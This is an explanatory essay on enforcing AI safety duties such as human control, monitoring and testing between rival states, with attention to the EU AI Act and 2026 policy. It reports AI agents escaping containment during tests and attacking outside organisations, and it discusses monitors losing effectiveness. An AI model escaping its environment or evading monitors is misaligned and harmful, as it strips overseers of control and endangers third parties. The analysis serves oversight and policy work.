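# Can national AI safety obligations be enforced between rival states?

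## What it means to enforce an AI safety rule across borders

AI safety obligations are duties of companies or governments to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. They include testing a model before its release, reporting accidents, and ensuring that people can direct, correct and stop the system. Legally binding obligations come mostly from national or regional law. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable systems. The two countries are rivals, and no court or police force has authority over both.

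In the summer of 2026, China's president, Xi Jinping, said he wanted AI "always under human control" and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, according to eNCA's *US, China, EU* (2026). If China wrote these demands into law, its developers would have to spend money and computing time on keeping their systems controllable, and might have to hold back a model that fell short. Their American competitors would have no matching federal duty, because Congress has passed no AI law and the White House relies on executive orders and voluntary promises.

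The problem is much the same in reverse. If Washington passed such a law, Chinese developers might well be under a similar one already, but Washington would still worry about whether they were complying. Under the Chinese rules that the Carnegie Endowment (2023) described, a developer files information about its algorithms with a government registry and has to pass a security self-assessment. This shows Beijing that the developer has complied, but it gives American officials no way to check whether the self-assessment was honest. In both cases, the country that takes its own rule seriously has to wonder whether it has only slowed itself down.

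### Where a state's power stops

In law, a state's jurisdiction is its authority to make rules, judge cases and compel obedience. Oxman (2007), in *Jurisdiction of States*, distinguishes these powers because their limits differ. A legislature can make rules about what foreigners do abroad if there is a sufficient connection with its own country, but its police cannot enforce those rules abroad.

The classic illustration is the collision of the French mail steamer Lotus and a Turkish collier, the Boz-Kourt, on the high seas on 2 August 1926, in which eight Turkish nationals died. The Lotus carried on to Constantinople, where the police arrested the French officer of the watch and a court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France objected that Turkey had no right to try him. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice,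 sided with Turkey. The judges held that a state may not use its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it, but that within its own territory it may apply its own law to things that happened abroad.

Turkey could prosecute the officer because the ship docked at Constantinople. If it had sailed to Marseille instead, Turkish law could still have covered him, but the Turkish police would have needed French consent to arrest him there.

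Serdy (2026), writing for the centenary of the collision, notes that the judgment now meets near-universal disapproval, and Oxman points out that later conventions on the law of the sea did not adopt its result for collisions. But the limit on acting in foreign territory does not depend on this case. Oxman gives it as a separate rule that a state may not send agents into another state's territory to arrest a person, seize property or carry out any other act of government without that state's consent.

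A recent American lawsuit shows how much a state can do within its own territory. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In November, California's Attorney General sued in a San Francisco court, seeking orders and fines in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. If the court grants them, it can enforce them because OpenAI has offices and money within its reach, but a judgment like this would not get a Californian inspector into a data centre in China.

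A country has some leverage over a foreign company that sells there, because the company has revenue to lose. This is how the European Union's AI Act can put pressure on developers based elsewhere. But the company's home government may resist. Oxman describes "blocking statutes", which some states use to forbid their nationals from cooperating with the enforcement of another country's law.

### Pledges, statutes, declarations and treaties

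Politicians use the word "commitment" for instruments that differ a great deal in whom they bind and in what happens after a breach.

A voluntary pledge applies only to those who sign it and is not legally binding. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed one with President Donald Trump. They promised internal controls, an independent auditor to assess them and a board committee to read the auditor's reports, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no mechanism for enforcing it. A company that breaks the accord risks damage to its reputation and perhaps a stricter law later.

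A domestic statute binds everyone it covers within the legislature's reach, whether or not they agreed to it. For example, California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that injures someone or does major damage to property. The reports go to the governor's emergency office, according to the California State Senate. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Foreign governments have no role in this process.

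A statute can also attach a penalty to an assurance that a company gave voluntarily. California sued OpenAI under the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, alleging in part that the company told the public its tests ran under strict control and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI did not have to give that assurance, but any fine would be based on a statute.

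A political declaration is a statement by governments that creates no legal duty. At the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, more than 20 nations, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged risks from the deliberate misuse of AI and from systems whose aims do not match their makers' intentions (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). A government that signed and then did nothing has broken no law, and other governments can do little more than embarrass it.

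A treaty legally binds only the states that consent to it. The consequences of a breach depend on the treaty's terms and on what the other parties are willing to do. Parties can also leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats the 1991 START treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear forces, as perhaps the closest precedent for an agreement to limit AI. START had detailed inspection rules and an article on how to end the treaty. Russia later suspended its participation in a successor treaty before that treaty expired (*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, 2026).

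Treaties of this kind also place their duties on governments, while companies do most of the work on frontier AI. To regulate OpenAI or Alibaba, each government would have to pass and enforce domestic rules. So an AI treaty needs each government to enforce rules on its own developers, and it needs governments to enforce the treaty on each other without a court backed by police.

No treaty between the United States and China limits frontier AI. The two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Finland, Norway and 20 other countries have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Union backs the proposal and that the United States opposes international regulation.

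### Compliance, verification and enforcement

Compliance means that a party's conduct matches its promise, whether or not anyone can check. Verification means gathering and judging evidence about another party's compliance. Enforcement means imposing consequences that make compliance the better choice or that stop a violation. People tend to confuse the three, and the history of nuclear agreements, which Wasil and colleagues review, helps distinguish them.

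Russia and the United States probably kept complying with New START, the successor treaty just mentioned, after they lost any good way to confirm each other's compliance. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, but both countries said they would stay within the treaty's limits on warheads and delivery systems.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations system, can do little beyond verifying compliance. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed a secret nuclear programme in Iran, and the agency then inspected and found that Iran had violated its obligations. The agency has no authority to punish states, but it could report Iran to the UN Security Council, which later imposed sanctions.

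A penalty gives a state a reason to comply with a rule only if complying lets it avoid or end the penalty. In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted inspections and limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, arguing among other things that it did not restrict Iran's missiles, and reimposed its own sanctions while IAEA reports still showed Iran keeping to the terms. As the sanctions tightened, Iran began to comply less. The sanctions may have served other purposes, but they did not enforce the deal, because Iran faced them whether it complied or not. To tie penalties to compliance, someone has to know which states are complying.

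### The systems and the machines

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Training builds or changes such a model, and inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. Both need computing capacity, or compute, which comes from specialised processors called AI chips. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres.

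*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) divides a developer's compute among three uses: serving customers, research that trains stronger models, and safety research. All three draw on the same chips, so chips used to serve customers one month can be used to train a stronger model the next. Counting chips therefore shows the parties to an agreement how much a developer could do, but not what it is doing.

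*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and notes that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips.

The leading American developers are the companies that signed the September pledge, except Nvidia, which mainly designs chips. Alibaba and DeepSeek are among the best-known Chinese developers. Both have published open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run or alter a copy, and the developer cannot recall it.

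### Five conditions

An AI safety obligation is enforceable between rival states only if all of the following hold:

1. The duty is definite enough that a party can break it.
2. Some authority or agreement covers the party.
3. Others can detect a breach.
4. They can detect it in time for a credible response.
5. Each state prefers joining and complying to racing.

The test applies to each obligation separately. A duty to report accidents might pass while a duty to stop training fails, or the reverse. An obligation must meet every condition to pass, so excellent inspections, for example, do not make up for having no response to what the inspectors find.

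A duty has to be definite, or nobody can show that anyone broke it. "Always under human control" doesn't specify which humans, what they must control, or how fast they must be able to act. The Californian reporting rule, by contrast, sets a deadline in days, so a court can check compliance once the date of discovery is settled. Vagueness does more damage between rivals than within a country, because a domestic court can decide what a loose phrase means, while two hostile governments will each interpret it in their own favour.

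A state can bind its own developers and put pressure on foreign ones that do business on its territory. It can enforce a rule against a laboratory that operates only in a rival state, or against the rival government itself, only through an authority or agreement that the rival government has accepted.

The Biological Weapons Convention clearly banned biological weapons, and the Soviet Union had accepted the ban, but the convention failed at detection because it has no formal process for inspections. Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union developed biological weapons in secret until defectors exposed the programme. Detection also matters before anyone signs, because a government that expects to be unable to catch cheating has good reason to stay out. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines verifiability as the extent to which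 states can determine whether others are complying, and argues that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on it.

Enforcement needs a separate condition about time because a breach may do harm that no later penalty can undo. Gan models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The danger is a breakout, a secret advance by a party that has promised restraint. The other side can answer only within a response window, before the advance becomes decisive. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch the halted leader. Two years in, it would need only 5.74 months, because in the model compute doubles every six months while the leader's capability stands still. Under those numbers, inspectors who took eight months to confirm a breakout would be fast enough at the start of the agreement but too slow two years later.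 Gan's inputs are illustrative and not estimates of any real country, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but it seems right that the window shrinks as long as compute keeps growing during a pause.

The response has to be credible as well as timely. In Gan's model, a government responds by restarting development if recovering its position is worth the added cost and risk. If the rival thinks the government would not find this worthwhile, the threat will not deter the rival.

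No one can force the United States or China into an agreement or keep them in it, so each has to expect to do better inside it than in a race. A shared interest in avoiding catastrophe is not enough. In Gan's model, both countries gain from mutual restraint, but each is still tempted to advance in secret. If both are racing, neither gains by stopping alone.

The other conditions matter even when this last one is met, because each state's preference for complying depends on what it believes about the other. Restraint may be attractive if the rival is also restrained and disastrous if the rival is racing, so a state's willingness to comply depends partly on being able to detect a breach in time. But monitoring can also make states less willing to join. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to assure others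 of compliance can itself threaten a state's security. Gan's model includes the resources spent on monitoring but not this security risk.

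## What a duty of human control and monitoring would require

In the second half of 2026, two Chinese leaders and a British leader called for controls on AI. Their statements are the closest thing to a first draft of an international duty of human control, but they are still far from a duty that a court or a rival government could apply.

### The Chinese and British calls

Xi Jinping called for human control of AI on 17 July, at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the official English version, Xi's *Full text* (2026), he asked for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" to prevent misuse and keep AI "always under human control". He named these four elements but did not explain what would trigger a warning, who would receive it, or what an emergency response would consist of. He also did not give any particular ministry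 or company a task, since the subject of his sentence is "we", in a speech about what "all countries" should do.

The Chinese wording is slightly softer. Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a commentary by the state news agency, quotes Xi as calling on countries to "promote the building of" such systems, where the English text has "put in place". Right next to this appeal for safety, Xi also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which Xinhua links to technical barriers and politicised cooperation. American officials would probably read that as a complaint about their export controls on chips.

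Chen Yixin, who runs the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, was more specific two months later. In an article for the internet regulator's magazine, he called for a platform to supervise AI security, monitor risks and give early warnings, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He also wanted stronger security reviews and faster work on laws covering AI research, development, use and oversight. These proposals cover three of Xi's four elements, but China Daily does not report Chen mentioning the fourth, emergency response.

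Unlike Xi, Chen had a definite audience, the Chinese state. The opening of his article, as published in Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026), presents the risk-control system as part of China's national security policy. A law of the kind he wants would bind developers in China but create no obligations to anyone abroad.

Chen also seems to have had risks other than runaway AI in mind. JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), on a Chinese financial news site, sets out the six risks in his article: political rumours made with AI, automated hacking, espionage and data leaks, foreign technology monopolies, strain on social governance, and changes in warfare. An AI system escaping human direction is not one of the six. The closest he comes is a concern about opaque algorithms and responsibility for automated decisions. In most of his examples, the danger is a person or a foreign government using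 AI. A monitoring platform designed around those dangers could work well for years without checking whether a model obeys its developer.

China already has some law on the subject. *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展* (Zou, 2026) describes a revised Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 and includes an article on AI, which requires the state to strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. Companies can't violate that article because it places no duties on them. Under other provisions, network operators that neglect their cybersecurity duties, with especially serious results, face fines of up to 10 million yuan, somewhat more than California's ceiling of $1 million per violation.

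The British proposal came on 30 November, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He wants the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China and Russia, to agree a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs it in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists the compact's four guardrails. The first is that AI should do what people want and that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". Second, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Third, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Fourth, the public should have confidence that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

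Governments would make this compact, but developers would do most of the work it requires, and Burnham has only asked them to be transparent and responsible. He offered them help from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. The compact would probably not be legally binding on governments either, because a G20 statement is normally a political declaration.

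The same British announcement contains a much firmer rule on cybersecurity. A bill would require providers of essential services such as health, energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and would extend the rules to data centres. A regulator could prove that a water company had missed that deadline, but it is hard to see how anyone would prove that an AI developer had not been "quick".

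### Five duties inside one phrase

"Human control" covers at least five duties that a developer could meet or fail separately. People might have to approve an AI system's consequential actions, be able to stop it, test it before release, monitor it while it runs, or direct the AI that builds other AI. The table states each duty as a claim that an outsider could in principle check. The numbers are illustrative, and no government has proposed them.

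| Duty | A claim that someone could check | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of consequential actions | No AI agent spends above a set sum, deletes critical data or widens its own permissions until a named person approves | Permission settings, approval logs, time spent on each decision, results of planted bad requests |
| Ability to stop a system | Staff can halt every copy the company runs within ten minutes, at any hour | Unannounced drills, an inventory of running copies |
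| Testing before release | No model reaches customers, or wide use inside the company, before it passes named tests | Dated results, a digital fingerprint matching the tested model to the one in use, repeat tests by outsiders |
| Continuous monitoring | A monitor covers all agent activity, and a person reviews each serious alert within an hour | Alert records, staffing records, the share of planted violations that the monitor catches |
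| Human direction of AI that builds AI | No large training run starts, and no safety control changes, without a decision by named people who can explain it | Decision records, interviews, accounts of computing use |

A reviewer who approves everything would satisfy a loosely written approval duty. If an agent sends one employee 2,000 requests in an eight-hour day, the employee has about 14 seconds for each, but the log will still show 2,000 human approvals. A low refusal rate doesn't prove that the reviewer is inattentive, since a well-behaved agent would produce one too. An inspector would learn more by inserting test requests that an attentive reviewer should refuse and counting how many are approved.

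A developer can shut down a model on its own servers, but not a stolen copy or an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. This creates an unresolved tension in Xi's speech, because he also urged countries to encourage open source. An open-weight model can comply if "human control" means that each operator can switch off its own copy, but publishing the weights is itself a violation if it means that the developer or a government can stop the model everywhere. China's leading developers publish open-weight models, so Beijing has a reason to prefer the first reading, though nothing in the speech rules out the second.

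The effect of a testing duty depends heavily on when it begins. A developer could test a model, train it further and release the altered version under the same name, which is why the table includes a fingerprint. A more serious gap arises if the duty doesn't cover use inside the company. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were still in testing, so a duty that applied only at public release would have come too late. Testing can itself do harm if the developer fails to contain the system, so a rule about test results would also need a rule about how to run the tests.

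A company could also comply with a monitoring duty in name only, by recording everything its agents do and employing nobody to read the records. California accuses OpenAI of something close to this in its lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, but the court has not yet decided whether the accusation is true. If it is, a duty merely to "have monitoring" would probably not have prohibited what OpenAI did.

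Human direction of AI that builds AI is the hardest of the five to define, and the one that worried Burnham most. He warned of development that involves few or no people, with systems improving themselves in ways nobody fully understands. The trend is well under way. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports from AISI's briefing to Burnham that OpenAI valued its research agents' September usage at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding their shares. Anthropic has estimated that AI led 26% of its research and development work.

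Neither figure shows that people have lost control, since a person can direct a great deal of work without doing it. But suppose an AI system proposes the next training run, writes the summary of the risks and drafts the minutes, and a committee of five signs. People formally made the decision, but if none of the five could have described an alternative or explained why they rejected it, their signatures are little evidence that people controlled it. An agreement could avoid disputes over what "direction" means by applying the duty only to a few large steps, such as starting a training run above a given size. Outsiders have some chance of detecting these, because large runs need a lot of chips. However, the smaller decisions would go unregulated, and together they may matter more.

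In all five cases, the developer's own records are the easiest evidence to obtain, but also the easiest to make look good. An inspector would learn more from drills and planted violations, but somebody other than the developer has to run them, and rival states would have to find a way to allow that without revealing their secrets.

### How Article 14 of the EU AI Act handles it

European legislators have already tried to write human control into law. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that develops it, to design it so that it can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. Most high-risk systems are used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and running critical infrastructure. The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must assign oversight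 to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The article is a good deal more specific than the Chinese and British calls. The provider has to enable the people in charge to do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
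- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The legislators clearly considered the reviewer who approves everything, since the article mentions automation bias, the textbook term for this problem. But it requires only that the reviewer be able to remain aware of the tendency. A provider might argue that an on-screen warning and an hour of training are enough, because the article sets no minimum time per decision or share of errors that the reviewer has to catch. The stop button is easier to check because an inspector can press it.

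The article contains only one requirement that an inspector can check by counting. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. An inspector can look for two names and two times. A missing second name is a clear breach, although even with two names, both people may have approved the match without properly checking it. The same paragraph exempts governments from the two-person rule in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

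Article 14 leaves two of the five duties largely uncovered. Testing comes under other articles. Human direction of AI that builds AI mostly falls outside the Act's scope, because the Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a system goes on the market. Article 14 was therefore not written to cover a model that helps to train its successor inside a laboratory. The Act has a separate chapter on the duties of general-purpose model developers, but the detailed language on human oversight is in the part about high-risk uses.

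In the EU, European standards bodies can translate words like "effectively" and "appropriate" into technical requirements, regulators can interpret them and enforce their interpretation with fines, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what they mean. Chinese law also relies on courts to interpret such terms. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued guidance telling judges to weigh an AI system's degree of autonomy and its technical transparency when they decide who is liable for harm, and Zou accepts that the meaning of those terms will have to be worked out in cases over time. If Washington and Beijing copied Article 14 into an agreement word for word, they would still have no court to decide what its terms mean.

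### Whether monitoring can supply the evidence

Several claims in the table depend on somebody being able to tell what an AI system is doing. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls this monitorability, the degree to which people can judge from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence whether it is working as intended. Good monitoring can catch a mistake or an unauthorised action and trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review. But many of the techniques are new, and AISI says their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

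AI models also seem to be getting harder to monitor. AISI warned in May 2026 that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode, and its researchers then tracked the properties that make models monitorable while testing frontier models before release. On 2 December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected. This evidence comes from one institute and doesn't show that monitorability is collapsing, but it would still be odd to draft a long-lasting agreement that assumes monitoring will stay as good as it is now.

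An alarm is good evidence that something went wrong, but a lack of alarms is evidence that all is well only to the extent that the monitor would have detected a problem. Monitors are becoming less likely to detect problems. A developer could therefore run the same monitoring system for three years and honestly report every month that it had found nothing serious, while each report gave its government, or a rival government, less information than the last.

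A useful duty would require monitoring and specify how well it has to work. For example, a developer might have to show for each new model that its monitor catches some minimum share of planted violations, and reduce what the model is allowed to do if the share falls short. Planted violations are only a stand-in for real ones, and a model might respond differently to each. But testing with them would at least give the parties a way to track whether monitoring is getting worse, which a promise to keep monitoring would not.

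The first of Burnham's guardrails, "AI does what we want", has a more basic problem. According to Faisal, AISI's leaders wrote to him on 29 November that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. If that is right, no developer can currently guarantee to meet the guardrail, taken literally. Governments could sign it as an aim, but as an obligation it would put every developer at risk of breach from the first day. Such rules tend to be enforced against nobody, or only against whoever is unpopular.

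Researchers and lawyers disagree about how much this matters for regulation. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that AI's capabilities have outpaced the ability to detect a loss of control, and that people cannot control what they cannot see. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that advances in capability must not make the systems harder to scrutinise. That points towards a duty covering how developers build models as well as how they monitor them. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more hopeful, and argue that rules can constrain development and deployment in ways that others can verify and independently audit.

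These positions are largely compatible. An auditor can establish that a company ran a test on a given date, that a named person authorised a training run, or that the stop drill took seven minutes, even if nobody can be sure what the model would do in an unfamiliar situation. Duties about process are therefore the better candidates for an agreement. But complying with them doesn't show that AI is under human control, and a government that claims it does overstates what it has checked.

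### Which systems a state would leave out

Xi's passage on control and Burnham's four guardrails don't mention armed forces. The EU AI Act, the most detailed legal text on human oversight, excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which are the uses a rival would fear most.

The United States has resisted an outside attempt to limit its military use of AI. Anthropic sought assurances that the armed forces would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. The majority accepted the government's argument that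 Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

This dispute between a government and a supplier doesn't show that Washington wants weapons without human control. A 2023 Pentagon directive required autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The government refused to give a private company a say. But a government that won't accept such limits from an American company seems unlikely to accept them more readily from Beijing. The dispute also shows that "human control" doesn't specify which humans should have control.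 Someone worried about a runaway system would see a developer's power to alter or restrict its model after delivery as a safeguard, while a general who depends on the model in a war would see it as a vulnerability.

China's position may be similar. According to JRJ, Chen wrote that whoever can use algorithms to perceive, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield. He listed this as a risk to China, but it reads more like a reason to compete than to hold back.

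Governments are dealing with autonomous weapons separately, and slowly. At a UN arms conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, they agreed to start developing international rules for these weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules, as The Science Diplomat reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The decision is progress because states have accepted that the subject needs rules. It also lets anyone negotiating a general duty of human control say that weapons are being dealt with elsewhere.

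A military exemption matters more because military and civilian AI are not separate technologies. Claude, for example, is a commercial product that the Pentagon also wanted to use. If an agreement exempted everything that a defence ministry owns or pays for, a state could move its most ambitious training run to the ministry while its civilian developers complied fully. A narrower exemption could cover particular uses, such as choosing targets, and keep the duties to test a model and to be able to stop it, whoever the customer is. Rivals would lose less by such a clause, but they might still refuse it because it would give outsiders a reason to ask about models that armed forces rely on.

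### Broad principles or precise duties

The main reason to start with principles is that governments will sign them. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which had no deadlines or inspections. A shared principle also gives officials who want stricter rules something to cite when they press their own governments. Burnham appears to favour this order at home too, and has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

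Principles also stay useful longer than precise rules. A treaty drafted in May 2026 around one method of monitoring models might have needed rewriting by December. Zou makes a similar point about Chinese rules on labelling AI-generated content, which need continual adjustment because the tools for removing hidden labels improve alongside the labels. Precise rules can also backfire. If an agreement counts human approvals, developers will produce approvals whether or not they improve oversight.

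But a principle alone does not meet the first of the five conditions, that a duty be specific enough for a breach to be identifiable. If a Chinese laboratory and an American one both let AI agents run most of their research, each government could truthfully say, by its own definition of control, that its own people remain in control and the other's do not.

The case for precision looks stronger, but governments needn't settle everything at once. They could agree on the principle, attach a short list of duties with numerical requirements, and set a date for revising it. The list could begin with reporting deadlines, stop drills and tests before wide use. Each revision would need both sides' consent, so the list could easily go unrevised. It would also start with the duties that are simplest to write down. Monitoring very capable models and directing AI that builds AI, where a failure could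 be worst, would wait for better methods.

AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. If the standards include deadlines and pass marks, governments will be able to consider requirements that a developer could fail to meet.

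## How far one country's AI law reaches abroad

Until governments agree on international standards, each has only its own law and whatever pressure it can put on companies based elsewhere. The European Union, for example, is questioning two American developers about what their AI agents did during tests, and in an extreme case it could order a model off the European market. But such pressure works only on a company that wants something the state controls, such as access to customers, chips or money in a local bank.

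### Five levers over a foreign developer

A government can require a foreign developer to test a model, file documents and name a local representative as conditions of selling in its market, and can block the service if the developer refuses. This works when the company expects to earn more from the market than compliance would cost, so it doesn't work on a company that never planned to sell there.

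A state can collect a fine from a foreign company that has a subsidiary, a bank account or money owed by customers within the state's reach. Without these, a fine is hard to collect, as European regulators found with Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet. The French data protection authority fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 and added €5.2 million the next year because the company had not shown that it was obeying the original order. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no place of business and no customers in the EU. American courts generally refuse to collect another country's fines, so the regulators had little to seize.

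A developer without enough chips has to rent them from a cloud company, and the state where that company operates can require the company to check its customers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. Such a rule can affect a developer that sells nothing in the United States. It fails if the developer owns its data centres, rents from a company elsewhere or uses an intermediary to conceal its identity. Officials also learn more from it about how much computing a customer used than about whether the customer tested the resulting model.

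Chip export controls go further, because they can deny a developer the hardware altogether. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and its rules extend to chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The controls work as long as few companies can make the chips and smuggling stays limited. But they are a poor way to enforce a safety duty, because a Chinese developer faces the same restrictions whether or not it tests its models carefully. The United States could offer chips in return for good conduct, but only if it were willing to supply its rival.

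Finally, a state can let officials or victims sue a developer for harm. Courts are more willing to enforce a foreign award of damages to a private victim than a foreign fine, although American and Chinese courts enforce each other's judgments only occasionally. Liability works best against a company with a lot to lose and a provable connection to the harm. Lawsuits usually come after the damage, and a company can't fully pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

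### What the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act is the most ambitious attempt to use the first two levers on AI developers. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) explains that it covers any company that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also covers foreign companies whose AI systems produce output used in the EU. Legislators added this rule partly to stop organisations from sending European data abroad for processing and bringing the results back. Read literally, the rule might even cover a provider in the United States, India or China because someone shared a single piece of content made with its AI on social media in Europe, an example Slaughter and May gives, though the EU seems very unlikely to pursue a small foreign company over one picture.

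The more important rules for frontier AI concern general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

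The Act places heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", a category it presumes to include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing; assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm; report serious incidents; and protect the models and their hardware against attack. The European Commission counts loss of control among these risks, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents.

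Much of this is as vague as Article 14, the Act's rule on human oversight, but a voluntary Code of Practice gives companies a more precise way to comply. For example, the Act requires them to report serious incidents, and the code sets deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta did not (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and can expect more questions.

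The Commission's AI Office supervises these providers directly and has three main powers, which Christoph describes as escalating steps. It can demand documents. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If a company offers to fix a problem, the Commission can make that promise legally binding.

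Under the EU AI Act, the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose AI models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. He gives a lower maximum of 1% for refusing information or access, but Article 101 of the Act applies the 3% maximum to those refusals too.

Legislators postponed part of the Act in 2026, so its rules become enforceable at different times:

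| Rules | Enforceable from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices, such as harmful manipulation | 2 August 2026 | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| Duties on general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2026 (2 August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025) | €15 million or 3% |
| Labels for chatbots, deepfakes and other AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
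| High-risk uses such as hiring and policing, including human oversight under Article 14 | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |

The world's most detailed law on human oversight will not apply to anyone for another year. The rules on general-purpose models are already in force and matter more for frontier developers, but they only describe risks for providers to assess and let each provider decide how people stay in control.

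### What Brussels has done with its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers whose models pose systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55.

The harder cases concern accidents in the summer. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model got onto the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026) reports for Euronews, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the office was asking frontier developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor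 model use. One question is whether they run models in environments that the models can't break out of.

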